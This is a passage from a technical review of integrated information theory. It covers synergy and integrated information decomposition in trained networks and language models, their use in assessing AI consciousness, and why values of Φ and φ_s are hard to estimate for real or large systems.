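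Shin and colleagues tested only one of GPT-2's 144 heads, and perplexity reflects prediction, not integration. If removing a head made no difference to the rest of a system, the head would not belong to the same complex as the rest, but the rest could still form one. Their paper also argues that GPT-2 processes each input without recurrent loops, which is a better argument and needs no experiment. *Intelligence Without Consciousness the Rise of the IIT Zombies* (2025) confirms by calculation that Φ is zero for eight feedforward networks, none of which is a language model.

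## Synergy inside trained networks, 2022 to 2026

Li and the Tehran team made language models small enough for PyPhi by reducing each hidden state to a few ON/OFF units. Other researchers keep many more of a network's parts and measure synergy, a narrower quantity than Φ. Synergy is information that several parts carry together and none carries alone. In 2026 researchers began citing a synergy result for language models as part of the evidence about AI consciousness.

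### Shared, unique and joint information

The two-input network that illustrated φ_feedforward is a simple example of synergy. Its output is ON exactly when the inputs differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). If the inputs are independent coin flips, each alone gives 0 bits of information about the output, but together they give 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, generalises this idea. It splits the information that two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, give about a target $Y$ into four amounts called atoms. Redundant information $R$ is available from either source, unique information ($U_1$ or $U_2$) from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ only from both together. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2021), in *What it is like to be a bit*, use eyesight as an example. Both eyes see much of the same scene, each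 eye also sees an edge that the other misses, and depth comes only from combining the two. The atoms have to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1;Y)&=R+U_1\\ I(X_2;Y)&=R+U_2\\ I(X_1,X_2;Y)&=R+U_1+U_2+S \end{aligned}$$

Standard information theory supplies the three left-hand sides, but there are four unknowns, so researchers have to add a formula for one of the atoms. A common choice sets redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts:

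$$R=\min\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}$$

For XOR this gives a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1 bit, as expected.

The formula gives an odder answer when the target records both coin flips. Each input gives 1 bit about the target, and the pair gives 2. The formula sets $R$ to 1, and the equations then force both unique atoms to 0 and synergy to 1, although it seems natural to credit each input with a unique bit. This happens because the formula compares only how much information the sources give, not whether they give the same information. Williams and Beer's original formula gives the same result in this case.

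### Following information from past to future

Partial information decomposition allows only one target, but each part of a changing system has its own future. *Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019) therefore extended it to *integrated information decomposition*, or ΦID. For two units, ΦID pairs each of the four atoms for how they hold information now with each of the four for how they hold it one step later, which gives 16 new atoms. For example, Un₁→Un₂ is information that moves from unit 1 to unit 2, and Syn→Syn, or persistent synergy, is information that only the pair carries at both moments. The 16 atoms add up to all the information that the pair's present state gives about its next state.

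Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, used the atoms to decompose older versions of Φ. Barrett and Seth's Φ_E is the sum of all the synergy atoms and the two transfer atoms, minus Red→Red, the information that both units hold at both moments. For two bits that always agree and never change, Red→Red is 1 bit and every other atom is zero, so Φ_E is −1. A revised measure, Φ^R, adds Red→Red back and gives 0 in this case.

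The same paper describes three two-unit systems that all have a Φ_E of 1 bit, but the bit comes from different atoms in each. The last two columns give values worked out from the definitions of Φ_G and φ_s.

| Rule for the next state | Only non-zero atom | Φ_E | Φ_G | φ_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 copies unit 1; unit 1 is random | Un₁→Un₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 1 is ON if the units differed; unit 2 is random | Syn→Un₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
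| Each unit is random, but units that matched still match, and units that differed still differ | Syn→Syn | 1 | 0 | Not defined |

In the first two systems, one unit has no inputs, so a one-way cut changes nothing and φ_s is zero. The third violates IIT's assumption that units do not influence each other within a time step. None of the three would count as integrated under IIT 4.0, though two of them have one bit of synergy under ΦID.

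ΦID does not calculate IIT's Φ, despite its name. It averages over a system's states and does not search for the weakest one-way cut. Luppi and colleagues explain that ΦID builds on IIT 2.0 because later versions stopped using Shannon's information theory, and they take no position on whether consciousness is identical with integrated information. ΦID accepts whatever probabilities the researcher supplies. According to Mediano and colleagues, its atoms describe causes if those probabilities come from interventions, but only predictive power if they come from a recording.

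### When synergy rose in small networks

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) studied when networks become more synergistic as they learn, in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. Most of their networks had one or two layers of ten neurons, and they trained ten copies for each condition. They treated pairs of neurons in one layer as the sources and the whole next layer as the target, then averaged over pairs. They reported synergy as a proportion of the total information, so when it rises, the share of redundant or unique information must fall.

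In the first experiments, feedforward networks were trained on XOR and on a task that only required copying one input. Disabling the most synergistic neurons lowered performance more than disabling the least synergistic ones, especially for XOR. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, became more redundant and more robust to damage.

The next networks controlled agents in a simulated 3D world. Each agent stood on a platform between barriers of two types, which encoded the inputs of a logic gate. It had to go forward or backward to find a reward. Synergy rose when agents moved from a two-input XOR task to a three-input one, even though they never mastered the three-input task. Synergy stayed the same when the platform got longer, which made agents repeat an action more often but gave them no new inputs to combine.

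In the last experiment, recurrent networks learned pairs of tasks in which they decided which of two signals was stronger. The signals arrived through two sets of inputs, and some tasks required the networks to ignore one set.

| Pair of tasks | Trained one after the other | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same set of inputs | Lower synergy, similar accuracy | Lower synergy, similar accuracy |
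| Each uses a different set | Lower synergy, partly forgets the first task | Higher synergy, performs both tasks |

Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports the flexible use of several kinds of input. The longer platform is a useful control because it shows that more training on new tasks does not raise synergy by itself. But a network that handles two sets of inputs may also contain neurons that carry unrelated facts to the next layer. As with the two recorded coin flips, the formula would count some of this as synergy even if no neuron depended on another. The team checked their results with two redundancy formulas, which agreed, but both give the odd answer for the coin flips.

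### A synergistic middle in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied ΦID to much larger networks. They wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that ranged from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had each model generate 100 tokens in reply. At every token they recorded the output of each attention head. That output is a vector, and they kept only its length:

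$$a_i(t)=\Big\lVert \sum_{s\le t} w_i(t,s)\,v_i(s)\Big\rVert$$

Here $w_i(t,s)$ is the weight head $i$ gives to token $s$ when the model is at token $t$, and $v_i(s)$ is the vector the head computes for token $s$. This gives each head a series of 100 numbers per prompt. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token to a few of its many "expert" modules, they used the experts' outputs instead.

They then calculated persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) and persistent redundancy (Red→Red) for every pair of heads and averaged the results over prompts. A head's synergy and redundancy are the averages of these values over all the pairs it belongs to. They ranked the heads on each quantity and subtracted one rank from the other.

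In the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models, the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic and the first and last layers as the most redundant. The ranks are relative and were rescaled for each model, so the plots show where synergy is concentrated, not how much a model has. Strong synergistic links formed a network with short paths between heads, while redundant links formed separate clusters.

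To test whether training produces this pattern, the team analysed copies of Pythia-1B saved at different stages of training. The earliest copies showed no pattern across layers, and the synergistic middle appeared gradually. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it can't fully explain the pattern. However, layers in a network with random weights have not yet specialised, so almost any sign of specialisation would probably appear during training too.

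The team also intervened on the models:

| Intervention | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disable heads or experts, most synergistic first | Disable them in random order, five times | Next-token predictions change more |
| Add noise to the most synergistic quarter | Add noise to random or redundant parts | Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, falls most; noise in redundant parts does least harm |
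| Train only the more synergistic half of the heads by reinforcement learning | Train a random half, or the more redundant half | Higher accuracy on MATH |
| Train the same halves on worked solutions (supervised training) | The same | No significant difference |

The training experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. After reinforcement learning, the synergistic half outperformed random heads with a Hedges' *g* of about 1.4, and redundant heads with a *g* of about 5.0. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, corrected for small samples. At 5.0, the two sets of runs hardly overlapped, but the gap in accuracy could still be modest if runs within each set scored almost alike.

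Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergy helps a model generalise, and that supervised training showed no advantage because it encourages memorising. However, the supervised runs learned from OpenMathInstruct-2 and the reinforcement runs from MATH's own training problems, and this difference in data could explain part of the contrast.

### What the ranking picks out

The interventions are good evidence that highly ranked heads matter to these models, but weaker evidence that they matter because of synergy. The main reason for doubt is the redundancy formula.

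Suppose two unconnected memory cells each keep their own value. Their next state records two separate bits, like the results of two coin flips. The formula gives spurious synergy both forward and backward in time. Persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) comes to 2 bits, which is all the information the cells have. Other atoms are negative and cancel it, so Φ^R is correctly zero, but a researcher who looks only at Syn→Syn will miss the cancellation.

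The copying pair A and B from the worked example shows the same problem. Its persistent synergy is 0.56 bits, and it would stay the same if each unit copied only its own previous state with the same reliabilities, although φ_s would fall from 0.49 to zero.

The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's redundancy formula, but Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the study used the minimum formula. The two formulas give the same answer for the memory cells.

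Each head's output gives some information about its own next output. For any two unconnected heads, persistent synergy is twice the smaller of these two amounts. Heads whose outputs are predictable over time but unrelated to one another will therefore rank as synergistic, while heads that rise and fall together will rank as redundant. The middle layers may simply contain heads that behave less alike. This would also explain the damage, because a head with no near-duplicate is harder to replace. The important property would then be unique information, not synergy.

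The paper does not report a simple control, which would pair one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt. This would preserve each head's own pattern over time but remove any interaction between the two. If the middle layers still ranked as synergistic, the ranking could not be due to interaction between heads.

Synergistic heads are mostly in the middle of the model, so comparing them with random heads also compares middle layers with all layers. Disabling synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer position. Researchers disagree about how important middle layers are. Some have removed them with little loss of performance, while others have found the richest representations there. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the removal studies may have used tasks that need little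 integration. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it directly.

Three simplifications limit the result in other ways:

- The study looks only at pairs. If an output depends on whether an odd number of three heads are active, no pair of them gives any information about it, so this method would miss the synergy entirely.
- The length of a vector says nothing about its direction. Two outputs with opposite meanings can have the same length.
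- The synergy values come from recordings of normal operation. All the heads process the same text, and a comma or a new sentence can change many of them at once. Two heads in the same layer can influence each other's later outputs only through the tokens the model generates, so much of what links them may be regularities in the text.

The team acknowledge the second of these and note that they left out the model's multilayer perceptrons, which contain a large share of its parameters.

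### Synergy as a test of emergence, and a self-repairing network

Riedl and Rosas want AI researchers to stop using "emergence" loosely. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. The same criterion would apply to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI.

In one example, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. Synergy and redundancy together predicted a group's success, but neither did alone. Groups seem to need agents that differ from one another but pursue the same goal.

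By this standard, the language-model study does not show emergent ability, because its target is the heads' next outputs, not the model's success at a task. It shows something closer to what Riedl and Rosas call emergence capacity, which is positive synergy between pairs of parts about their joint future. With the minimum formula, however, the two unconnected memory cells would also have this capacity. Riedl and Rosas warn that the formula may not suit every kind of data, that some requirements behind the alternatives are incompatible, and that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources. Their proposal makes claims of emergence easier to compare, but only between studies that use the same formula and baseline.

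Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, studied a grid of cells that all run the same small neural network, trained to grow into a picture of a lizard and repair it when damaged. Each cell has 16 internal values. They applied ΦID to pairs of these values, and used partial information decomposition to study how a cell combines its own state with signals from its neighbours. Synergy dominated while the picture was stable, and redundancy increased during repair. This fits the link between redundancy and robustness that Proca and colleagues found with dropout. Unlike the feedforward XOR networks, the cells influence one another in both directions, so φ_s could be positive for a suitable description of the grid, but the synergy values do not show whether it is. Masumori and colleagues present these values as descriptions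 of the network's activity, not as evidence of direct causation.

### From synergy to consciousness

The argument that synergy bears on consciousness comes from brain research. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, calculated persistent synergy between 454 brain regions from scans of 100 people at rest. They found a set of highly synergistic regions that gather information from the rest of the brain and send it back out. In 15 volunteers under anaesthesia and 22 patients with disorders of consciousness, these regions integrated less information than in people who were awake. Integration recovered when the volunteers woke up.

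The language-model study copied this approach and found a similar arrangement, with redundancy near the input and output and synergy in between. A team from Google DeepMind and several universities then used the result in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, their September 2026 framework for assessing whether an AI system is conscious. The framework has five levels of description: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organism, and the organism with its environment. For each level, it lists features that would count in favour of consciousness under theories that regard that level as decisive.

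One feature at the computational level is information integration, which requires the whole to carry more information than the sum of its parts. The paper concludes from the architecture alone that language models have little of it, because attention computes "pairwise interactions, not genuine global interdependence". It then cites the synergistic core as evidence that trained models have more integration than their architecture suggests. But this evidence is all pairwise measurements, so it doesn't answer the paper's objection.

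Synergy does not change the assessment at the level of physical causal structure. The paper finds that the hardware moves data through shared circuits on a fixed schedule, and that there is no mutual constraint between the transistors that run one attention head and those that run another.

The framework combines such judgements with a person's confidence in each level. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness runs from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. According to the paper, these figures illustrate how much the assumptions matter and are not an established range. The synergy result would not change the estimate of someone who thinks only physical structure or living bodies matter. The paper's authors include supporters of quite different theories and do not necessarily share all the views in it.

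One of them, Fernando Rosas, also co-wrote both network studies of synergy, the brain study, the proposal about emergence and the papers that introduced ΦID. The case would be stronger if an unconnected group repeated the language-model analysis with a different redundancy formula, though the overlap in authorship does not make the results wrong.

On the weak reading of IIT, the synergistic core is relevant but limited evidence. The weak reading requires a measure to track differences in conscious state, and the anaesthesia results give some support for synergy as such a measure in human brains. Language models have nothing comparable to waking from anaesthesia. Disabling the synergistic heads makes a model perform worse, but this would happen whether or not the model had any experience. At most, the result supports the claim that trained models resemble brains in one respect that may be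 connected with consciousness.

On the strong reading, the result is not evidence, even if every synergy value is correct. A feedforward XOR network has synergy but a φ_s of zero. The copying pair A and B has a positive φ_s, although each unit's next state depends on only one other unit, so there is nothing to combine. Synergy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for integration as IIT defines it. IIT also does not treat the attention heads as physical units, because they are parts of a program.

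## Whether any such estimate can be accurate

None of the measures that researchers apply to large networks uses IIT's own formulas on the whole network. Barrett and colleagues think it is a mistake to expect the results to come close to the true Φ. They argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems, that nobody has computed it for one, and that the published values for brains are proxies rather than approximations.

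### Proxies and approximations

An approximation needs a target with a definite value and a known limit on the error. Newton's theory of gravity approximates a rocket's path because physicists can calculate how far its answer could be from general relativity's. A country's gross domestic product is only a proxy for its standard of living. The two tend to rise together, but no formula connects them, so nobody can calculate the error.

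Collecting more data makes an estimate of Φ_E more accurate without making it converge to φ_s. If A affects B but B does not affect A, a longer recording brings the estimate closer to 0.53 bits, while φ_s is zero. Φ_G, Φ_r and persistent synergy would also converge to their own values. PyPhi's shortcut of trying fewer cuts is closer to an approximation because its answer can only be too high, although finding out by how much requires the full calculation.

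### Whether there is a value to approximate

IIT's formulas require the probability of each next state given the present state alone, and for many descriptions of a system there is no such probability. Suppose someone describes the noiseless copying pair as one large unit that counts as ON whenever A is ON. A and B copy each other, so A always returns to the state it had two steps earlier. The large unit therefore stays constant if A and B started out alike and alternates if they started out different, but its present state does not determine which will happen. Mathematicians call such a description non-Markovian.

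Finding the right grain under IIT requires comparing every possible description of a system. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a single non-Markovian description leaves the result undefined, and that brains are non-Markovian at the grains scientists normally use. Giving every past history equal weight might fix this, but they point out that the result does not always converge as the histories get longer, for example in a random walk. They suspect that the theory may have to be rewritten to use only a system's state at a single instant.

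Supporters of IIT have a partial answer. Mayner and colleagues describe a procedure that derives a large unit's probabilities from the table for the smallest units. It follows the smallest units through each step and then groups the resulting sequences into states of the large unit. If B is equally likely to be ON or OFF, the large unit in the example has a one-half chance of being ON next. The procedure gives a definite number if smallest units exist and have a finite number of states. Barrett and colleagues doubt that such units exist, because the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields that change in continuous time.

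### Networks with known rules

A network as its program defines it has smallest parts and exactly known rules, so much of this objection does not apply to it. The Φ values of the block-catching animats, for example, are exact for the grain the researchers chose. But the animats' logic gates exist only in a program, so these values do not contradict Barrett and colleagues' claim that nobody has computed Φ for a real system.

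An analyst of a trained network still has to include everything that affects its next state. An LSTM stores two numbers for each hidden unit, and a description that records only one of them is non-Markovian. When a transformer generates text, each step depends on stored information about all the earlier tokens. The four components that Li extracted from one layer leave out almost all of that information.

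Continuous activations cause a different problem, because IIT has to weight all states equally and there is more than one way to do this over a continuous range. Storing each activation in a finite number of bits does not settle the choice. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers extend to about 65,000 in either direction, but nearly half of the storable values lie between −1 and 1. A unit is therefore in that range nearly half the time if every storable value gets equal weight, but only about 0.002 per cent of the time if equal stretches of the number line do. The two choices would generally give different values of Φ for the same network, and the program's rules give no reason to prefer either.

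The formula is also still changing. The 2025 revision gives deterministic networks a φ_s of zero, and it changed the result of one of the IIT group's own examples. In that example, two units, each roughly an AND gate, can count either as a pair or as one larger unit, and a parameter *p* sets how often they come ON when both were OFF. At *p* = 0.05, the larger unit had the higher φ_s under the earlier formula, but the pair does under the revised one. The larger unit now has the higher φ_s only when *p* is above 0.096. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argued that if consciousness is identical with Φ, no alternative formula should be consistent with the theory's starting points.

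### One unit that nobody records

He and colleagues set these questions aside and studied a case in which φ_s certainly has a value. They tested how well an experimenter could measure φ_s in networks of four and five binary units, some built by hand and some random, without knowing the networks' rules. Their paper also covers trained recurrent networks and language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, but for those they measured the size of the circuit that carries an answer, not φ_s.

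One example uses the four-unit parity network described earlier, with different reliabilities. An experimenter sets all four units, lets the network take one step, and records units 1, 2 and 3. Unit 4's reliability affects only its own next state, so it has no effect on the recorded data. The table shows φ_s when the three recorded units each have a reliability of 421/512, or about 0.822. The values follow from He and colleagues' formula for this network.

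| Reliability of the unrecorded unit | φ_s in ibits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 421/512 | 1.13 |
| 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 |

Every row produces the same data, but the values of φ_s differ by up to 1.13 ibits. Any valid 95 per cent interval for φ_s must therefore be at least 1.02 ibits wide on average, however many trials the experimenter runs. For comparison, no four-unit network can exceed 1.21 ibits under the revised formula. A difference of 1.13 ibits is an extreme case, because it requires four exactly equal reliabilities. In the other configurations that He and colleagues examined, the interval must be at least 0.30 ibits wide.

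Recording a second step helps because unit 4's state then affects the others, but the signal is weak. Lowering unit 4's reliability by about three percentage points changes the chance of certain recorded patterns by less than one point. If two units of a five-unit network are unrecorded, even an endless recording of the others determines only a combination of the two hidden reliabilities, which leaves about a third of φ_s undetermined. Setting one of the hidden units by hand removes this ambiguity.

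Someone with a network's weights can record and set every artificial neuron, so this obstacle can be avoided for open models. It remains when a company keeps a model's internals private or when an analyst includes only a few of the network's components.

### Why φ_s jumps

φ_s can change abruptly even when everything about the network is known. The calculation selects a cut by its loss per connection, but φ_s is the total loss of that cut. If a tiny change in the network makes a different cut the best choice, φ_s can change a great deal.

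He and colleagues prove this for another four-unit parity network, in which units 1, 2 and 4 have reliabilities of about 0.801, 0.889 and 0.824. Of the two candidate cuts, one removes the three connections from the other units to unit 3, which makes unit 3 random. The other removes ten connections and makes units 1, 3 and 4 random.

When unit 3 has a reliability of 0.75, the probability that all four units are correct is 0.440. The small cut loses 0.440 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5), or 0.257 ibits. The large cut loses 0.873 ibits, the sum of the corresponding amounts for three units. The table repeats the calculation after a one-point increase in unit 3's reliability.

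| Reliability of unit 3 | Small cut: total loss | Per connection (3) | Large cut: total loss | Per connection (10) | φ_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.257 | 0.0858 | 0.873 | 0.0873 | 0.257 |
| 0.76 | 0.269 | 0.0897 | 0.893 | 0.0893 | 0.893 |

φ_s more than triples, although neither cut's total loss changes much. The switch happens at a reliability of about 0.758, where the two cuts have equal losses per connection. Their total losses are therefore in the same ratio as the numbers of connections they remove, 3 to 10, and that ratio alone determines the size of the jump. The cuts don't have to be exactly tied on either side of the switch for the jump to occur.

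To see how common such jumps are, He and colleagues generated 400 random networks. In half of them, connections could only make units more likely to come ON, and in the other half they could have either effect. Starting from each state with a positive φ_s, the team gradually changed the connection strengths in random directions. They found 849 jumps along 1,976 paths, and 99 per cent of the jumps changed φ_s by 25 to 100 per cent of the larger value. In 720 cases the cut that determines φ_s changed. In the other 129 the selected cause or effect state changed, and all but one of these jumps took φ_s to or from zero.

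Nobody has measured how often training causes a jump of this kind, but one would be easy to misread. A researcher who calculated φ_s at two points in training might report that integration had tripled, even though one unit had only become one percentage point more reliable. Listing the losses for the leading cuts along with φ_s would reveal this.

### Good models with the wrong φ_s

A researcher who does not know a network's rules can fit a model to its behaviour and calculate φ_s for the model. A study by He and colleagues tested this on random four-unit networks, using 262,144 transitions for each fit. They set the starting states and used models of the correct mathematical form. The fitted models predicted the networks almost perfectly, but φ_s was wrong by more than 20 per cent in 1 per cent of the fits.

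So 99 per cent of the fits were within 20 per cent, which is fairly good, but the conditions were much better than in any study of a language model. Li also estimated a 16-state table, but from at most 1,000 tokens and without interventions or a known form for the rules. The errors are also concentrated near the jumps, where a close fit does not rule out a large error. For one network near a jump, the fitted model's φ_s was about 2.5 times the true value during part of the fitting.

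### What an experiment can establish

He and colleagues address this by establishing a lower bound on φ_s instead of estimating its exact value. In the first parity network, φ_s is 1.13 when all four reliabilities are 421/512, but it drops to 0.33 if one unit is very slightly less reliable. Ordinary estimates that landed on the wrong side of this jump were off by 0.80 ibits. A lower bound of 0.31 holds on both sides, and 65,536 transitions were enough to establish it in every simulated experiment.

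Claims of this kind can still take many observations to establish. In the second network, suppose unit 3's reliability is half a percentage point above the switch. φ_s is then about 0.90, so the claim that it exceeds 0.5 is true by a wide margin. Yet by He and colleagues' formula, even an experimenter who knows the wiring needs at least about 50,000 transitions on average to establish the claim with a 5 per cent risk of error. Their simulated tests needed 8 to 14 times the theoretical minimum. Halving the distance to the switch quadruples the number of transitions needed, because the experimenter has to find out which side of the switch the network is on. Among 5,241 true claims about random versions of this network, the number needed at the 99th percentile was 880 times the median.

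A supporter of IIT can also reply that φ_s is not the amount of consciousness. When He and colleagues lowered one reliability in the first parity network by 0.0001, φ_s fell from 1.13 to 0.33. But the full cause–effect structure, whose total is Φ, changed by only 0.02 per cent, and the same four units remained the complex, so the theory's implications for consciousness hardly changed in this example.

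The reply holds only if the complex stays the same. If an overlapping set of units had a φ_s of 0.5, it would become the complex when the original's φ_s fell from 0.89 to 0.27, and Φ would then describe a different system. He and colleagues report the stability of the full structure for one network, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

### Ties and more than one answer

Exact ties are common in hand-designed networks because their units are often identical. The six-unit ring has a φ_s of 1.74 only because ties are resolved in favor of the larger total loss. If one link were slightly less reliable, φ_s would fall to about 0.87. No experiment on a physical system could establish that all six links were exactly equally reliable.

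The tie rule also seems to fit poorly with one of IIT's own principles. Albantakis and colleagues justify looking for the weakest cut by a "principle of minimal existence", according to which nothing exists more than the least it exists. When two cuts tie, choosing the one with the smaller total loss would seem to fit that principle better. A defender can reply that loss per connection is the proper comparison and the rule only breaks ties, but the choice of rule still doubles the ring's φ_s.

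An older dispute concerns ties in IIT 3.0, which occur when a group of units has two possible causes that score equally well. Hanson and Walker (2023) argue in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* that Φ is not well defined, because one system can have several values. They wrote an algorithm that lists every value the definition allows. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) explains that Φ depends on the chosen cause's whole probability distribution, not just its score. Choosing the other cause can therefore change Φ.

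IIT 4.0 reduces the problem of tied causes, because Φ is now a sum of scores and tied causes have the same score. But relations still depend on which units a cause involves. Suppose a distinction has a value of 0.54 and its effect is "B is ON", while "B was ON" and "C was ON" tie as its cause. If B is chosen, the cause and effect overlap completely and their self-relation adds 0.54 to Φ, but if C is chosen, they don't overlap and nothing is added. A rule for breaking ties can make Φ unique, but that choice of rule then has to be justified within the theory.

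Trained networks rarely have exactly equal weights, so exact ties should be less common in them. Ties could still occur if an analyst rounds activations to ON and OFF or estimates a probability table from a short recording, because many of the probabilities are then simple fractions.

### From four units to billions

Even a perfect measurement of a small network would be little guide to a large one. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, derived upper limits on IIT's quantities for a system of *n* two-state units. Under the 2023 formula, φ_s cannot exceed *n*(*n* − 1), the largest number of connections a cut can remove. The noiseless copying pair reaches this limit, with a φ_s of 2.

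The revised formula has a much lower limit. He and colleagues show that a network has its highest possible cap when the cap equals the value *t* that solves

$$t\,(1+2^{t})=n$$

For one unit this gives 0.43, the maximum that Mayner and colleagues found for a single unit that keeps its own state. For four units it gives the 1.21 mentioned earlier. The table extends both limits to larger systems.

| Units | Limit on φ_s, 2023 formula | Limit on φ_s, 2025 formula | Largest possible number of relations |
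|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 1.21 | 32,767 |
| 6 | 30 | 1.54 | about 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 90 | 2.00 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |
| 1 billion | about 10¹⁸ | about 25 | a number with more than 10^300,000,000 digits |

For a system of a billion units, one change to the formula lowers the limit on φ_s from about a billion billion to about 25. The limit on Φ remains enormous because Φ adds up relations.

These limits give only the maximum a real network could score. Adding one unit with no inputs to a highly integrated network makes the φ_s of the enlarged set zero, so size alone does not indicate where between zero and the limit a network falls. The values of a network's parts also depend on one another, so one cannot measure a few small pieces and multiply to get the value of the whole. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that the distinctions in a system of more than one unit cannot all reach their individual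 maximums. For instance, if every unit is completely determined by its own previous state, larger groups contribute nothing.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi accept that exact calculation is not feasible for realistic systems and present their bounds as a first step towards approximations. They suggest that a very rough estimate may be enough to distinguish a densely connected, grid-like network from one that breaks up into small complexes, because they expect the first to have an astronomically higher Φ. This is a reasonable hope, but someone would first have to show that the large network is a single complex, which means comparing its φ_s with that of every overlapping set.

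The most useful shortcuts for calculating Φ rely on symmetry. In one family of regular systems, the number of cuts to check for a group of units grows only in proportion to the group's size. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) uses ideas from physics to study the problem in very large systems. But a trained network usually has millions of different weights and little symmetry to exploit. Nobody has yet found a way to calculate Φ for such a network with a known limit on the error.
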